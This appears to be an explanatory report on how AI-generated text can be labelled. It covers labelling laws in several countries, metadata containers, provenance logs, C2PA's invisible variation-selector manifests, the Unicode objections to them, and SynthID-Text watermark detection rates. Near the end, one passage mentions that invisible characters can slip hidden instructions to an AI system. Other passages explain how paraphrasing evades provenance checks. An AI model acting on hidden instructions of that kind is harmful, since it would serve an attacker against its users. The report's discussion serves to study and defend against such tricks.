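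SB 1000 moved the Act further from visible notices by deleting providers' duty to offer users the option of adding one to images, video and audio. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible notice is still the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both arguments seem reasonable and would also apply to text.

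From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment by the California Legislature will require large platforms in the state to check the content they distribute for standardised information about its origin. According to GovBuddy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the state amended this part of the Act again in September 2026. A paragraph pasted into a post would contain no metadata for the platform to find.

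### South Korea accepts a notice

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its labelling duty covers text because it applies to generative AI output in general. A company that offers a generative AI service must tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and must label the service's output. The Act is stricter about realistic AI-made sound, images and video, which must have a label that users can clearly recognise.

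The Act's enforcement decree, which contains the detailed rules, accepts either a label that people can perceive, such as a visible notice on text, or one that only software can read, such as metadata. A company that chooses the software-only label must also tell the user at least once, in writing or speech, that AI generated the output.

The message goes to the person using the service, who may not be the one who reads the text. The duties apply to businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. A town that only uses a chatbot to draft its flood advice is a user under the Act, so it presumably does not have to pass the label on to residents. This leaves a large gap compared with the EU's rule for deployers.

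### India's definition excludes ordinary text

India amended its rules for online intermediaries, such as social networks and hosting services, in February 2026. The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information", which it defines as audio, visual or audio-visual information that seems real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the genuine thing. This definition would cover a realistic AI-made image of a flooded street, but it does not cover an AI-written notice on a town's website.

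An October 2025 draft had a broader definition, covering any artificially created or altered information that reasonably appeared authentic or true. This could easily have included a news article, but the final version removed that possibility.

A service that lets people create the content India does regulate must both add a prominent label and embed permanent metadata or a similar record of origin, as far as this is technically feasible.

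The table compares how the different rules treat an ordinary AI-written text.

| Rules | Is text covered? | Is a visible notice enough? | Is metadata enough? | Who must act on text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes in a chat window; files also need metadata | No, unless the user asks for output without a visible label | AI service, platform and the user who publishes |
| California | No | No notice needed | No metadata needed | Nobody |
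| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Only if the company also tells the user that AI generated the text | Businesses that offer AI products or services |
| India | No, under the February 2026 definition | No notice needed | No metadata needed | Nobody |
| EU | Yes, with exceptions | For a deployer, yes; for a provider, no | For a provider, only in narrow cases; for a deployer, no | Provider and deployer |

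## Why plain text has no place for metadata

The EU's Code and China's rules both require metadata in AI-generated files, but in practice neither requires it for the words in a chat window, because of how computers store text.

### What an image file has and a text file lacks

Computers store files as bytes, and only some of the bytes in an image file describe the picture. A PNG file begins with eight bytes that identify the format, followed by a series of blocks that each start with their length and type. One block gives the width and height, others contain the pixels, and optional ones can hold notes such as the author's name. An image viewer skips any block it doesn't need, so an AI company can add "AI-generated" to the file without changing the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares this with the way many phones save camera settings, time and location in their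 photos.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* likewise separates a file's digital content, such as its pixels, from the metadata about it. The specification defines an open standard for manifests, which are signed records of where content came from. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

A plain text file has no such blocks. If someone saves the word "Flood" as a .txt file, the file contains five bytes, one for each letter. Programmers usually write them in base 16:

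| Text | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Flood | 46 6C 6F 6F 64 |
| AI:Flood | 41 49 3A 46 6C 6F 6F 64 |

The second row shows the word after a program has put "AI:" in front of it as a label. This adds three bytes to the file, and nothing distinguishes them from the other five. A word processor would include the label in its character count, a search for "AI" would find it, and a reader would see it. The label might therefore be a decent visible notice, but it is part of the text rather than metadata.

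Some text files begin with three extra bytes that identify the encoding, but these have no room for anything else. A .txt file also has a name and a date, but the operating system stores those outside the file.

Two programs could agree to treat certain characters as a signal. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, gives the example of 01 54 69 6D 65 73 02, where the font name "Times" sits between the control codes 01 and 02, which don't stand for letters. A program that follows this convention would interpret "Times" as an instruction about fonts, while any other program would treat the sequence as seven characters of text. The Unicode Consortium therefore regards such conventions as outside its standard.

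Invisible characters can also cause problems in ordinary software. BASHing data's *How to watermark a UTF-8 plain text file* (2021), a post on a data-processing blog, describes adding one control code to a line of text. The code was invisible in a terminal but showed up in two text editors and a word processor, and a standard file-identification tool classified the file as "data" instead of "text". Other invisible characters are harder to notice, but they too become part of the text.

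The Unicode Consortium has dealt with a similar problem. Its standard contains invisible characters that were once meant to indicate a text's language, but the Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* now advises against using them for this and recommends giving the language outside the plain text.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) wrote that people who work on Unicode might read Article 50 as referring to structured formats such as PDF and HTML, but they worried that EU regulators might expect metadata even in a .txt file. The final Code, published five months later, makes an exception for free-form text that seems to cover the contents of a .txt file.

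### Where metadata goes when text has a container

Most text reaches its readers inside a container such as a file, web page or email. A .docx Word document, for example, is a compressed folder of smaller files. One contains the text and another contains the document's properties, so a program can delete or replace either one entirely without changing the other.

An HTML file consists entirely of ordinary characters but can still hold metadata, because browsers follow shared rules about which characters to display. A browser treats "<p>" as the start of a paragraph and doesn't show it, but a simple text editor shows all three characters. The software library *c2pa-structured-text* (Docs.rs) puts a C2PA manifest into HTML comments, which browsers don't display. It can also put one in the comments of program code and in the opening lines of files written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting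 text.

Programs that request text from an AI model usually receive it as JSON, a format made up of named fields. A simplified response might be {"model": "example", "ai_generated": true, "text": "Flood"}. The label and the word arrive together but in separate fields, so the receiving program can use one without the other.

Such fields could hold much more. *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (2026) proposes publishing AI content with a structured record of the model, the prompt, the time, any later editors and a digital signature. This record would help someone check whether an answer followed its instructions, but it would also make the prompt public, which many users would presumably prefer to keep private.

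| Container | Where metadata can go | When it usually disappears |
|---|---|---|
| .txt file | Nowhere inside the file | There is none to lose |
| Word document | Document properties | When someone copies the words out, and sometimes on conversion |
| PDF | Document properties or an embedded record | When someone copies the words out, and sometimes on conversion |
| Web page (HTML) | The page's head section, comments, or attributes of a paragraph | Head section and comments: normally on copying; attributes: often on pasting |
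| Markdown or program code | Opening lines or comments | When someone copies only the other lines |
| JSON response | Fields next to the text | When a program displays only the text |
| HTTP response, which delivers a web page | Headers sent before the page | When someone saves or copies the page |
| Email | Headers such as sender and date | When someone copies the message text |

*General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, gives the general rule that formatted text is plain text plus added information, so software can always strip the added information and leave the plain text. In every row of the table, the words remain complete and readable without the metadata.

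### The flood text from chat window to website

In the running case, a label can disappear without the official removing it. Suppose the company behind the chatbot does more than the Code requires and puts an AI label in each container it controls.

The 300 words reach the official's browser as one field in a response from the company's server. Other fields might name the model and identify the text as AI-generated. The chat page extracts and displays only the text, which separates it from the other fields and the HTTP headers before the official does anything with it.

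When the official selects the answer and copies it, the browser usually puts two versions on the clipboard, one with only the characters and one in HTML with formatting such as headings, bold type and links. Neither normally includes the page's head section, so a label there is lost. A label attached to each paragraph as an HTML attribute could still be in the HTML version. A "copy" button can work differently, because the company's code determines what goes on the clipboard.

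If the official writes emails in plain text, the email program uses only the characters, and the paragraph label is lost. A program for formatted email will probably use the HTML version, but it may first remove any attribute it doesn't recognise. The email also gets its own metadata in the headers, which accurately identify the official as the sender but don't show who or what wrote the 300 words.

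A week later, the official pastes the text into Word. The email's headers are not copied. Word keeps some of the formatting unless the official pastes only the text. It also adds properties to the new file, and these probably identify the official rather than the chatbot.

The last paste is into the town's content management system, the software its web editor uses to publish pages. Many such systems accept only a list of permitted HTML elements and attributes, partly for security and partly to remove the clutter that word processors add. Headings and links usually survive. An unfamiliar attribute probably would not, even if it had survived the earlier steps. The Word file's properties were never on the clipboard. The system then adds its own information, such as a page title and a publication date.

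Someone who retypes a paragraph keeps only its characters, and perhaps not all of them. A screenshot keeps only a picture of the text. The screenshot file has room for metadata, but that metadata would describe the screenshot rather than the text. Bontcheva and colleagues use the term "analog hole" for the most extreme case, in which someone displays digital content and records it again, for example by filming a screen. Anthropic warns its users that format conversion, re-saving and screenshots can all strip a file's metadata. By contrast, a watermark in the wording stays with the words, at least until someone edits them heavily.

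The metadata could reach the website intact in one case, where the chatbot produces a finished Word file with signed metadata and the town offers that same file as a download. A resident can then still check the signature. But if the web editor opens the file, corrects a date and saves it, the signature will no longer match the contents, if the program keeps the signature at all.

The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires signatories to preserve existing metadata, where feasible, when their AI systems transform a labelled file, and to forbid users from intentionally removing it. Neither measure helps much when an official copies a paragraph out of a file, because copying removes nothing from the file and the paragraph never contained the metadata.

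### Storing the record somewhere else

If the text can't carry a record, the provider can store it elsewhere and let people look it up. In *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023), the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked how C2PA would work for AI-generated text. It noted that the leading open-source tool handled images, video and audio, but could also put the signed record in a separate "sidecar" file.

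C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* suggests a larger version, a manifest repository, for formats such as text that can't embed a manifest. A web server can send the repository's address in an HTTP header. This could work for the town's own page, since a resident's browser would receive the header with the text. But the server sends the header only with the page, so a resident who found the same advice in a neighbour's email would have only the words to search with.

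*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, points out that a valid signature on a record doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. For example, a signed record could truthfully state that a chatbot produced a draft but omit the three people who rewrote it.

### Why an exact match fails so easily

The simplest way to find a record from the words alone is to use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the content. C2PA requires every manifest to include at least one hash that ties it to its file, and generally recommends the SHA-256 method. The same bytes always produce the same hash, and for practical purposes no other bytes produce it. A provider could therefore store the hash of each answer and later compare it with the hash of a suspect text.

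SHA-256 is designed to produce a very different hash after even the smallest change to a text. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the hash begins with ef537f25. Comparing the two hashes therefore can't show that the sentences differ by only one character.

The flood text's hash can change even if nobody edits the text. Word often replaces straight apostrophes with curly ones as people type, and other programs change line breaks or spaces. A curly apostrophe is a different character with different bytes, so a single one changes the hash of the whole text. A provider can reduce the problem by standardising apostrophes and spaces before calculating the hash. It could also hash each sentence separately, so that one edit would affect only one match. But if the web editor changes "2 m" to "two metres", that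 sentence no longer matches. Very short sentences can also produce false matches, because a person may have written exactly the same one.

### Searching for similar wording

A provider can instead store the full text of its answers and search for the closest one. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested this approach. In one version, a program turns each text into a list of numbers, y, that represents its meaning. It compares the suspect text, y′, with every stored answer, yᵢ, and keeps the highest score:

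score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

An identical text scores 1, and rewording usually lowers the score. The program reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more reworded answers but also flags more human writing. The researchers got better results with an ordinary search method that compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight.

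Researchers stored 3,000 answers from a language model, reworded them with another program, and set the matching threshold so that 1% of human-written texts produced a false match. The word-based search found every unchanged answer and, across three models, between 96% and 98% of the most heavily reworded ones. Those are impressive results for unlabelled text, but a 1% error rate still means about ten false matches for every 1,000 human-written texts checked.

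A real log would be far larger. Krishna and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million stored passages, again generated by a language model. As the database grew from one million passages to 15 million, the search found fewer of the reworded passages. Its success rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text based on books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text based on Wikipedia. A popular service may answer millions of requests a day, so even the largest test covered perhaps a few days of output. The Wikipedia result is more worrying for the town, because many of the chatbot's users may ask for factual advice about floods.

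Length mattered even more. With two million stored passages, the search found fewer than a quarter of reworded texts when the texts were only 20 tokens long, or about 15 words. Results improved quickly with longer texts and began to level off at 50 tokens. Because 50 tokens is well below the Code's 200-token threshold for watermarks, a log might help with a short storm warning.

Common wording is hard to trace using a provider's log of chatbot output, whatever the length of the text. "Do not drive through flood water" could come from a chatbot, a fire service or a worried parent, and a match in the log is little evidence of which. Like a watermark, a log can also flag human writing that the chatbot only corrected, because the provider stores the corrected version as the chatbot's output.

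Determined users can also defeat the search by rewording the text. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites a test in which five successive rounds of rewording cut detection accuracy by 75%. It was unclear whether the reworded texts kept their meaning, so some of those failures may have been correct results for texts that had changed too much to count as the same text.

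Only the company that runs a model can keep a complete log of its answers, so nobody can keep one for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

### What a log costs in privacy

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a log for ChatGPT would need about 5 terabytes of storage a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. ChatGPT's use has grown since then, but the cost of storage is still unlikely to stop a large AI company from keeping such a log.

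The contents of the stored answers are a bigger concern, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the answers often repeat the details. Even a search tool that returns only "match" or "no match" can reveal private information, since someone could submit guesses about what another person had asked. Storing hashes instead of the answers would expose less, but it would again limit the tool to exact matches.

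Bontcheva and colleagues set conditions for signatories that choose to keep a log. It must cover only the system's output, and users must control what goes into it and how long it stays. The provider must delete the log once it has served its purpose. These protections are sensible, but they make the log less useful. The town's flood advice could stay online for ten years, but if the town had asked for deletion after a month, a resident who checked later would find no match.

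The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes opening such records to everyone. AI companies would let search engines index their free chatbots' answers, with users' prompts and personal information removed, so that anyone could search for an exact match. The proposal acknowledges that someone might still identify a user by reading several answers together. It suggests deleting neighbourhood names and shuffling the answers, which would probably help a little. It also considers including only users who agree, but warns that this could make the results much less reliable. A resident who found no match for the flood advice could not then tell whether a person had written it or the official had declined to share the chat.

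## Storing metadata in invisible characters

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the C2PA standard, has nevertheless devised a way to put a signed record inside plain text. It published version 2.3 of its technical specification on 5 January 2026 and lists plain text documents among the newly supported file types (C2PA, 2026).

The method writes the manifest in characters that readers normally can't see and adds them to the end of the text. If the official in the running case copies the chatbot's whole answer, the copy can include the manifest, whereas it would not include a record in a file header.

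### What variation selectors are for

Unicode has 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that specify the form of the character before them. For example, one makes a double exclamation mark appear as an ordinary text symbol, and another makes it appear as an emoji. Others specify which shape of a Chinese character to display.

The Unicode Consortium keeps lists of the pairs of character and selector that have an effect. If a program doesn't support a pair, it shows the first character as usual and ignores the selector, so old software can display new text sensibly. For the same reason, a long run of selectors is often invisible on screen, and C2PA's method depends on this.

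Constable and Hadley quote C2PA as saying it chose these characters because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are still valid Unicode. C2PA wants programs to treat the marked text like any other text, including when people copy and paste it.

The number of selectors is also convenient. A byte has 256 possible values, so every value can have its own selector.

### Turning a manifest into characters

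Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is free software that carries out the conversion. The company describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification, and it has a commercial interest in the method because it sells a service that creates and signs manifests.

The selectors occupy two ranges in Unicode, one of 16 characters and one of 240. Taken in order, a byte with value b becomes:

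- U+FE00 + b, if b is below 16
- U+E0100 + (b − 16), if b is 16 or more

Before the conversion, the software puts the manifest in a wrapper. The wrapper begins with eight fixed bytes, "C2PATXT" followed by a zero byte, which let other programs recognise it. A version number, the manifest's length and the manifest itself follow in that order. The table shows how some of the fixed bytes turn into characters.

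| Byte in the wrapper | Value | Invisible character | Size in a text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 67 | U+E0133 | 4 bytes |
| 2 | 50 | U+E0122 | 4 bytes |
| P | 80 | U+E0140 | 4 bytes |
| Final zero | 0 | U+FE00 | 3 bytes |

The software then adds the whole run to the end of the text, with one more invisible character, U+FEFF, in front of it.

### Tying the manifest to the words

C2PA requires every manifest to include a hash of the text, so nobody can move the manifest to a different text unnoticed. Because the manifest is stored in the text itself and a hash can't cover the place where it is stored, the manifest also specifies which bytes to leave out. In one example in the specification, the software skips 4,213 bytes, starting at byte 9,960.

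The recorded length of the skipped part must be exact, but variation selectors take up three or four bytes each, depending on the values they represent. The wrapper's length therefore depends partly on the signature inside it. The signature also protects the recorded length, so that length has to be set before signing. The specification prescribes padding for the wrapper, presumably so that software can choose a length first and fill any unused space afterwards.

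According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library for the method, the program calculates the hash after removing the wrapper and converting the remaining text to a standard form called NFC. Unicode can represent a letter such as "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same but have different bytes, and a program may replace one with the other when someone copies the text. After conversion to NFC, they produce the same hash.

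NFC doesn't convert curly apostrophes to straight ones or remove extra line breaks, so either change still breaks the match.

### Checking a marked text

To check a text, a program has to:

1. find U+FEFF followed by a run of variation selectors, and turn the run back into bytes;
2. confirm that the wrapper has the right opening bytes, version and length;
3. verify the manifest's signature and decide whether to trust the signer;
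4. remove the wrapper, calculate the hash of the remaining text and compare it with the one in the manifest.

The two free libraries handle the wrapper, and *c2pa_unstructured_text* can also compare the hashes. A program needs other C2PA software to verify the signature.

If every step succeeds, the result is stronger evidence than a statistical watermark. It shows that a particular signer issued a record for exactly these words, and an accidental match with human writing is practically impossible. The method works as well on a 40-word storm warning as on a long report, so it could cover texts below the Code's 200-token threshold. Verifying a signature requires no secret key, so anyone with suitable software can do the check without asking the chatbot's provider.

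If the program finds no manifest, the user learns very little, because a person may have written the text, the provider may not use C2PA, or the invisible characters may have been lost before the check.

Encypher defines separate error messages for wrappers that are corrupted, empty or shorter than their stated length. Another covers texts with more than one wrapper, which could easily happen in ordinary use. If the official combines two chatbot answers into one page and both wrappers survive, the library reports an error, even though a chatbot wrote both halves.

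### Visible blocks for code and a separate method for web pages

C2PA offers two other ways to attach manifests to text, and advises using invisible characters only where no other method is feasible.

C2PA uses a block in the comments of source code, configuration files and markup that begins with "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" and ends with "END C2PA MANIFEST", each between rows of hyphens. The documentation of *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* shows the block in the comment styles of languages such as Python, SQL and CSS, and in the notes of a common subtitle format. A programmer who opens the file can see the block and knows that it isn't part of the code.

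The block contains either the web address of a manifest or the manifest itself in base64, which represents bytes as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Here the hash covers the file's exact bytes, without conversion to NFC. *c2pa_unstructured_text* explains the difference by noting that a code file normally keeps the same bytes on disk, whereas text copied through a clipboard may arrive in a slightly different form.

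For web pages, the manifest goes in the head section, which browsers don't display. The page can include the full manifest there, encoded as base64, or link to one stored elsewhere, which Encypher marks as preferred. A page can have only one manifest. The town could use this method for its flood advice, but its own system would probably have to create and sign the manifest, because the company behind the chatbot never sees the finished page.

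Encypher's library recommends a method for each file type but doesn't require it. A Markdown file, for example, can carry metadata in a visible block or in a run of invisible characters. The block is easier to inspect, but the invisible characters are more likely to survive if someone copies the text out of the file.

### How much space the manifest needs

UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, needs one byte for an English letter. It needs three bytes for each of the first 16 variation selectors and four for each of the other 240. If all 256 byte values occur equally often in a manifest, the average is:

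(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 3.94 bytes per character

A 2,000-byte manifest then becomes 2,000 invisible characters, which take up about 7,900 bytes. The official's 300 words take up about 1,800 bytes, at roughly six bytes per word, including the space after it. The invisible part is therefore more than four times as large as the text it describes.

The equal spread of byte values is an assumption, though a fairly good one for signatures and hashes, whose bytes look random. Whatever the mix of values, 2,000 bytes of data take up 6,000 to 8,000 bytes in this form, plus a little for the wrapper. Assuming an equal spread, a manifest of 4,213 bytes, the length in the specification's example, would need about 16,600 bytes.

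Base64 is more compact because it turns every three bytes into four one-byte characters. The table compares the methods for the same 2,000-byte manifest.

| Method | What a person sees | Size of the manifest in the text | What happens when someone copies the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Usually nothing | About 7,900 bytes | The manifest may come along if the selection includes the end |
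| Visible block | A block in a comment, when viewing the file's source | About 2,700 bytes, or one web address | The manifest stays behind unless the selection includes the comment |
| Web page | Nothing on the page itself | About 2,700 bytes, or one web address | The manifest stays behind |

Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since 7,900 bytes is smaller than most photographs on the town's website. Length limits are more troublesome, because a program that includes invisible characters would count about 3,800 in the flood text, while a reader sees only 1,800. For a 40-word storm warning of about 240 bytes, the invisible part would be about 33 times as large as the visible text. An online form with a 500-character limit would have to reject the combined text or cut it short, and cutting from the end would damage the manifest first.

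### What breaks the link between manifest and text

Suppose the official pastes the marked answer into an email below "Dear Anna", and the email program keeps every character. The manifest survives, but its hash covers only the 300 words of the answer, so a program that checks the whole email, greeting included, finds a mismatch. The program might be able to recover the original text by counting back from the wrapper, because the manifest records how many bytes came before the wrapper, and this count is the only record of where the chatbot's answer began.

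The mismatch becomes permanent when the web editor changes "2 m" to "two metres". The manifest is still readable and its signature is still valid. It shows that the company signed some text and that the words on the page differ from it, but not whether the editor changed one measurement or somebody attached the manifest to an unrelated article by a human author. A detector that ignored every mismatch would miss lightly edited AI text, but if it reported all mismatched text as AI-generated, people could be wrongly accused of using a chatbot.

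Excerpts cause a similar problem. If a resident copies a paragraph from the middle of the advice, the copy doesn't include the manifest. A copy of the last paragraph may include it, but the hash covers all 300 words and won't match the excerpt.

The label can also be lost by accident. Websites often clean submitted text, for example to make searches work properly or to stop fraudsters from hiding something in it, and this may remove invisible characters. Other programs may display the characters as empty boxes, and an editor who sees hundreds of them below the flood advice will probably assume that something has gone wrong and delete them.

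Encypher says the characters survive copying and pasting. This is plausible for a direct copy between two programs that keep all Unicode characters, but the company gives no figures for common email programs, word processors or publishing systems, and the flood text passes through all three. The method probably works best when someone forwards a whole answer unedited, perhaps in a chat app.

### The proposal for an AI character

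Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, suggested a much smaller mark in 2025. In proposal L2/25-241, he asked Unicode to add two invisible control characters. One would indicate that an AI system had generated a text, and the other that AI developers did not have consent to train AI on it.

In *Recommendations to UTC #185 (October 2025) on Script Proposals*, Kučera, Pournader and colleagues (2025) reviewed the idea for Unicode's technical committee. They considered the information "higher-level markup", which belongs in a format built on top of plain text. They also warned that control characters can interfere with searches and with text shaping, the process that joins and positions letters in scripts such as Arabic. Unicode had already deprecated or abandoned several similar attempts, including language tags and characters for annotations between lines.

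The committee took no action on the two characters, but it asked one of its members to draft an FAQ on the problems of exchanging metadata through invisible control characters (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 185*, 2025).

A single AI character would avoid some of the C2PA method's difficulties. It would add at most four bytes, so it would fit in any storm warning, and it would have no hash for an edit to break. But it would also have no signature. Anyone could add it to a human-written text or delete it from an AI-written one, and a detector couldn't identify who had added it. It would be about as trustworthy as a typed "AI-generated" notice, but readers wouldn't see it.

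### Whether the C2PA method follows the Unicode standard

C2PA's method needs no new characters, so it didn't need Unicode's approval. Constable and Hadley wrote their paper in January 2026, after learning that the method was in C2PA's specification. Constable represents Microsoft on the committee and Hadley represents Adobe. Both companies are founding members of C2PA, so it is a little surprising that C2PA apparently hadn't asked Unicode for its opinion.

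Constable and Hadley mainly object that the method uses valid characters in a way that does not conform to the Unicode standard. The standard describes a variation sequence as an initial character and one selector, and anyone who claims to follow the standard is bound by that description. A run of 2,000 selectors doesn't fit it. However, they acknowledged that the chapter on variation selectors doesn't explicitly mention conformance, so C2PA could reasonably have misread it.

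They also accepted that the reviewers' usual arguments against invisible characters probably wouldn't have been an adequate answer to C2PA. A run of invisible characters at the end of a text is unlikely to disrupt searches or text shaping, because it doesn't interrupt any words. This gives C2PA's design an advantage over control characters scattered through a text.

Constable and Hadley thought the EU's rules might explain C2PA's urgency, and they expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should be outside the scope of Article 50. They misstated the possible fine as €35 million, when it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The €35 million figure comes from the AI Act's penalty for prohibited uses of AI, where the percentage is 7%.

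According to the Unicode Consortium's records, the committee discussed the paper that month. Members talked about fragility, security and conformance, and noted that embedding metadata inherently creates structured data. This point helps reconcile C2PA's method with the conclusion by Bontcheva and colleagues that plain text can't carry metadata. Once a program has to treat the visible words and the invisible characters differently, the text has become an informal container, even in a .txt file.

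The committee also recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, to be handled by Leonard Rosenthol. It gave members two tasks to clarify the standard, one on the difference between pure plain text and plain text used as the source of a structured document, as in HTML, and one on improper uses of variation selectors.

### Changes for Unicode 18.0

*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposed new definitions for the next version of the standard. A variation sequence would consist of exactly one suitable visible character or space, followed by one selector. Any selector outside such a pair would be "misplaced".

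Every selector in a C2PA wrapper would be misplaced under this definition. Even the first follows U+FEFF, which can't begin a variation sequence because it is a formatting character.

Most programs currently ignore misplaced selectors. Freytag and colleagues also propose that programs show each one as a missing character, typically an empty box, rather than interpret or ignore it. If the town's web browser followed this recommendation, up to 2,000 boxes could appear after the flood text. A C2PA checker would also go against the recommendation whenever it decoded a manifest.

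Their reason is security. Attackers can use invisible characters to disguise one text as another or to slip hidden instructions to an AI system, and displaying the characters exposes these tricks. But a program can't easily show suspicious invisible characters while leaving harmless ones hidden unless it recognises and trusts C2PA's wrapper. Even then, a user might forward a manifest without knowing what it records.

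The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced in May that version 18.0 would revise the text on variation sequences and conformance because the earlier wording was "not completely clear". It directed reviewers to section 3.6.2 of the draft, where Freytag and colleagues had proposed to put their definitions, so it seems to have accepted at least the need for formal definitions. A change in the standard would still take time to reach users, because every browser, phone and word processor needs an update before it displays text differently.

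C2PA kept the method in version 2.4 of its specification, despite Unicode's objections. But its guidance still lists text among the formats that can't embed a manifest.

C2PA could perhaps avoid misplaced selectors by putting one after each visible character or space. Freytag and colleagues want programs to keep ignoring a single selector in that position, because Unicode may give the pair a meaning later. The flood text has about 1,800 characters, so it could hold about 1,800 bytes, slightly too few for a 2,000-byte manifest. A storm warning could hold only about 240 bytes. Spreading the selectors through the text would also put invisible characters inside every word, where they could disrupt simple searches. C2PA would then lose the advantage that Constable and Hadley recognised in its design.

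## How well statistical watermarks mark text

For free-form text, the EU's Code relies on a single mark, a statistical watermark in the model's word choices. Google and Anthropic use SynthID-Text, and OpenAI has developed its own method, textGrain. In good conditions, both let a detector recognise most long passages of ordinary prose. Short texts, code and edited texts are much harder to recognise. Published detection rates for SynthID-Text on 200-token passages range from 39% to 89%, depending on the test conditions.

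### How SynthID-Text picks a word

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random. SynthID-Text replaces part of this randomness with numbers that the provider can reproduce later.

The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to calculate a value between 0 and 1 for each candidate for the next token. Without the key, these values look random. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on a related watermark, describes the next stage as a tournament. The software draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities, pairs them off and keeps the one with the higher value in each pair. It repeats this with new values until one candidate is left.

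Suppose the chatbot in the running case has written "The river has" and is choosing between "risen" (50%), "climbed" (30%) and "swollen" (20%). A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates, and the software happens to draw "risen", "climbed", "risen" again and "swollen". The key produces these values:

| Candidate | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| risen | 0.31 | 0.90 |
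| climbed | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| swollen | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In round 1, "climbed" beats one "risen" and "swollen" beats the other. "Climbed" then beats "swollen", so the chatbot writes "The river has climbed". Different preceding words would give different values, and another candidate might win. Over many such sentences, "climbed" still appears about 30% of the time.

Real versions have more rounds. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested SynthID-Text with 10, 20 and 30 rounds. A literal tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates for each token of text, so the software instead calculates each possible token's chance of winning and draws once from those probabilities.

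To check a text, a detector with the same key recalculates the values of its tokens. "Climbed" scores 0.755, the average of its two values. The detector then averages the scores of all the tokens. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because whoever wrote it chose the words without the key, while marked text tends to score higher. The detector doesn't need the prompt or a record of the conversation.

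Later rounds add less signal because the remaining candidates are more alike, so one version of the detector gives the early rounds more weight. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) found that this weighting made little difference. Google DeepMind also proposed a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids it in its own tests, partly because such a detector's behaviour depends on the texts used to train it. That is a drawback if the result may be used to accuse someone.

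### Why length and word choice matter

*TextSeal* scores a text of N tokens with this formula:

z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

S is the sum of the token scores in a text of N tokens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of a token's score in unmarked text. If the watermark raises the average score by δ, then S − Nμ₀ is about Nδ, and z is about δ√N/σ₀. The signal therefore grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long has twice the signal.

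The size of δ depends on how much choice the model had. In the simplest case, a one-round tournament between two words that each have a 50% chance, the two candidates differ half the time. The winner then has the larger of two random values, which averages 2/3. The other half of the time, both candidates are the same word, and its value averages 1/2. The overall average is about 0.583, or 0.083 above unmarked text. If one word has a 95% chance and the other 5%, the candidates rarely differ, and the average is only about 0.016 above unmarked text. The detector would need about 28 times as many of these tokens to get the same signal.

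Some tokens carry no signal. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation. The emergency number in the flood text would be similar. Official notices tend to be full of street names, dates and telephone numbers, which makes them harder to mark than chatty articles of the same length.

Other watermarks have the same difficulty. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight methods on seven tasks with three levels of freedom in word choice, and found that they tended to perform inconsistently across the levels.

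### An independent test of SynthID-Text

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two fairly small models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark and twice without. One unmarked answer used the same random seed as the marked one, and the other used a different seed, to show how much two unmarked answers differ. The researchers did the same with 364 programming problems, taking ten samples for each.

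With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found 39% of the marked 200-token prose passages from each model. At 400 tokens, it found 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama. The 300-word text about the town's flood defences is roughly 400 tokens long, so at these rates the detector would miss more than four in ten texts like it, even if nobody had edited them.

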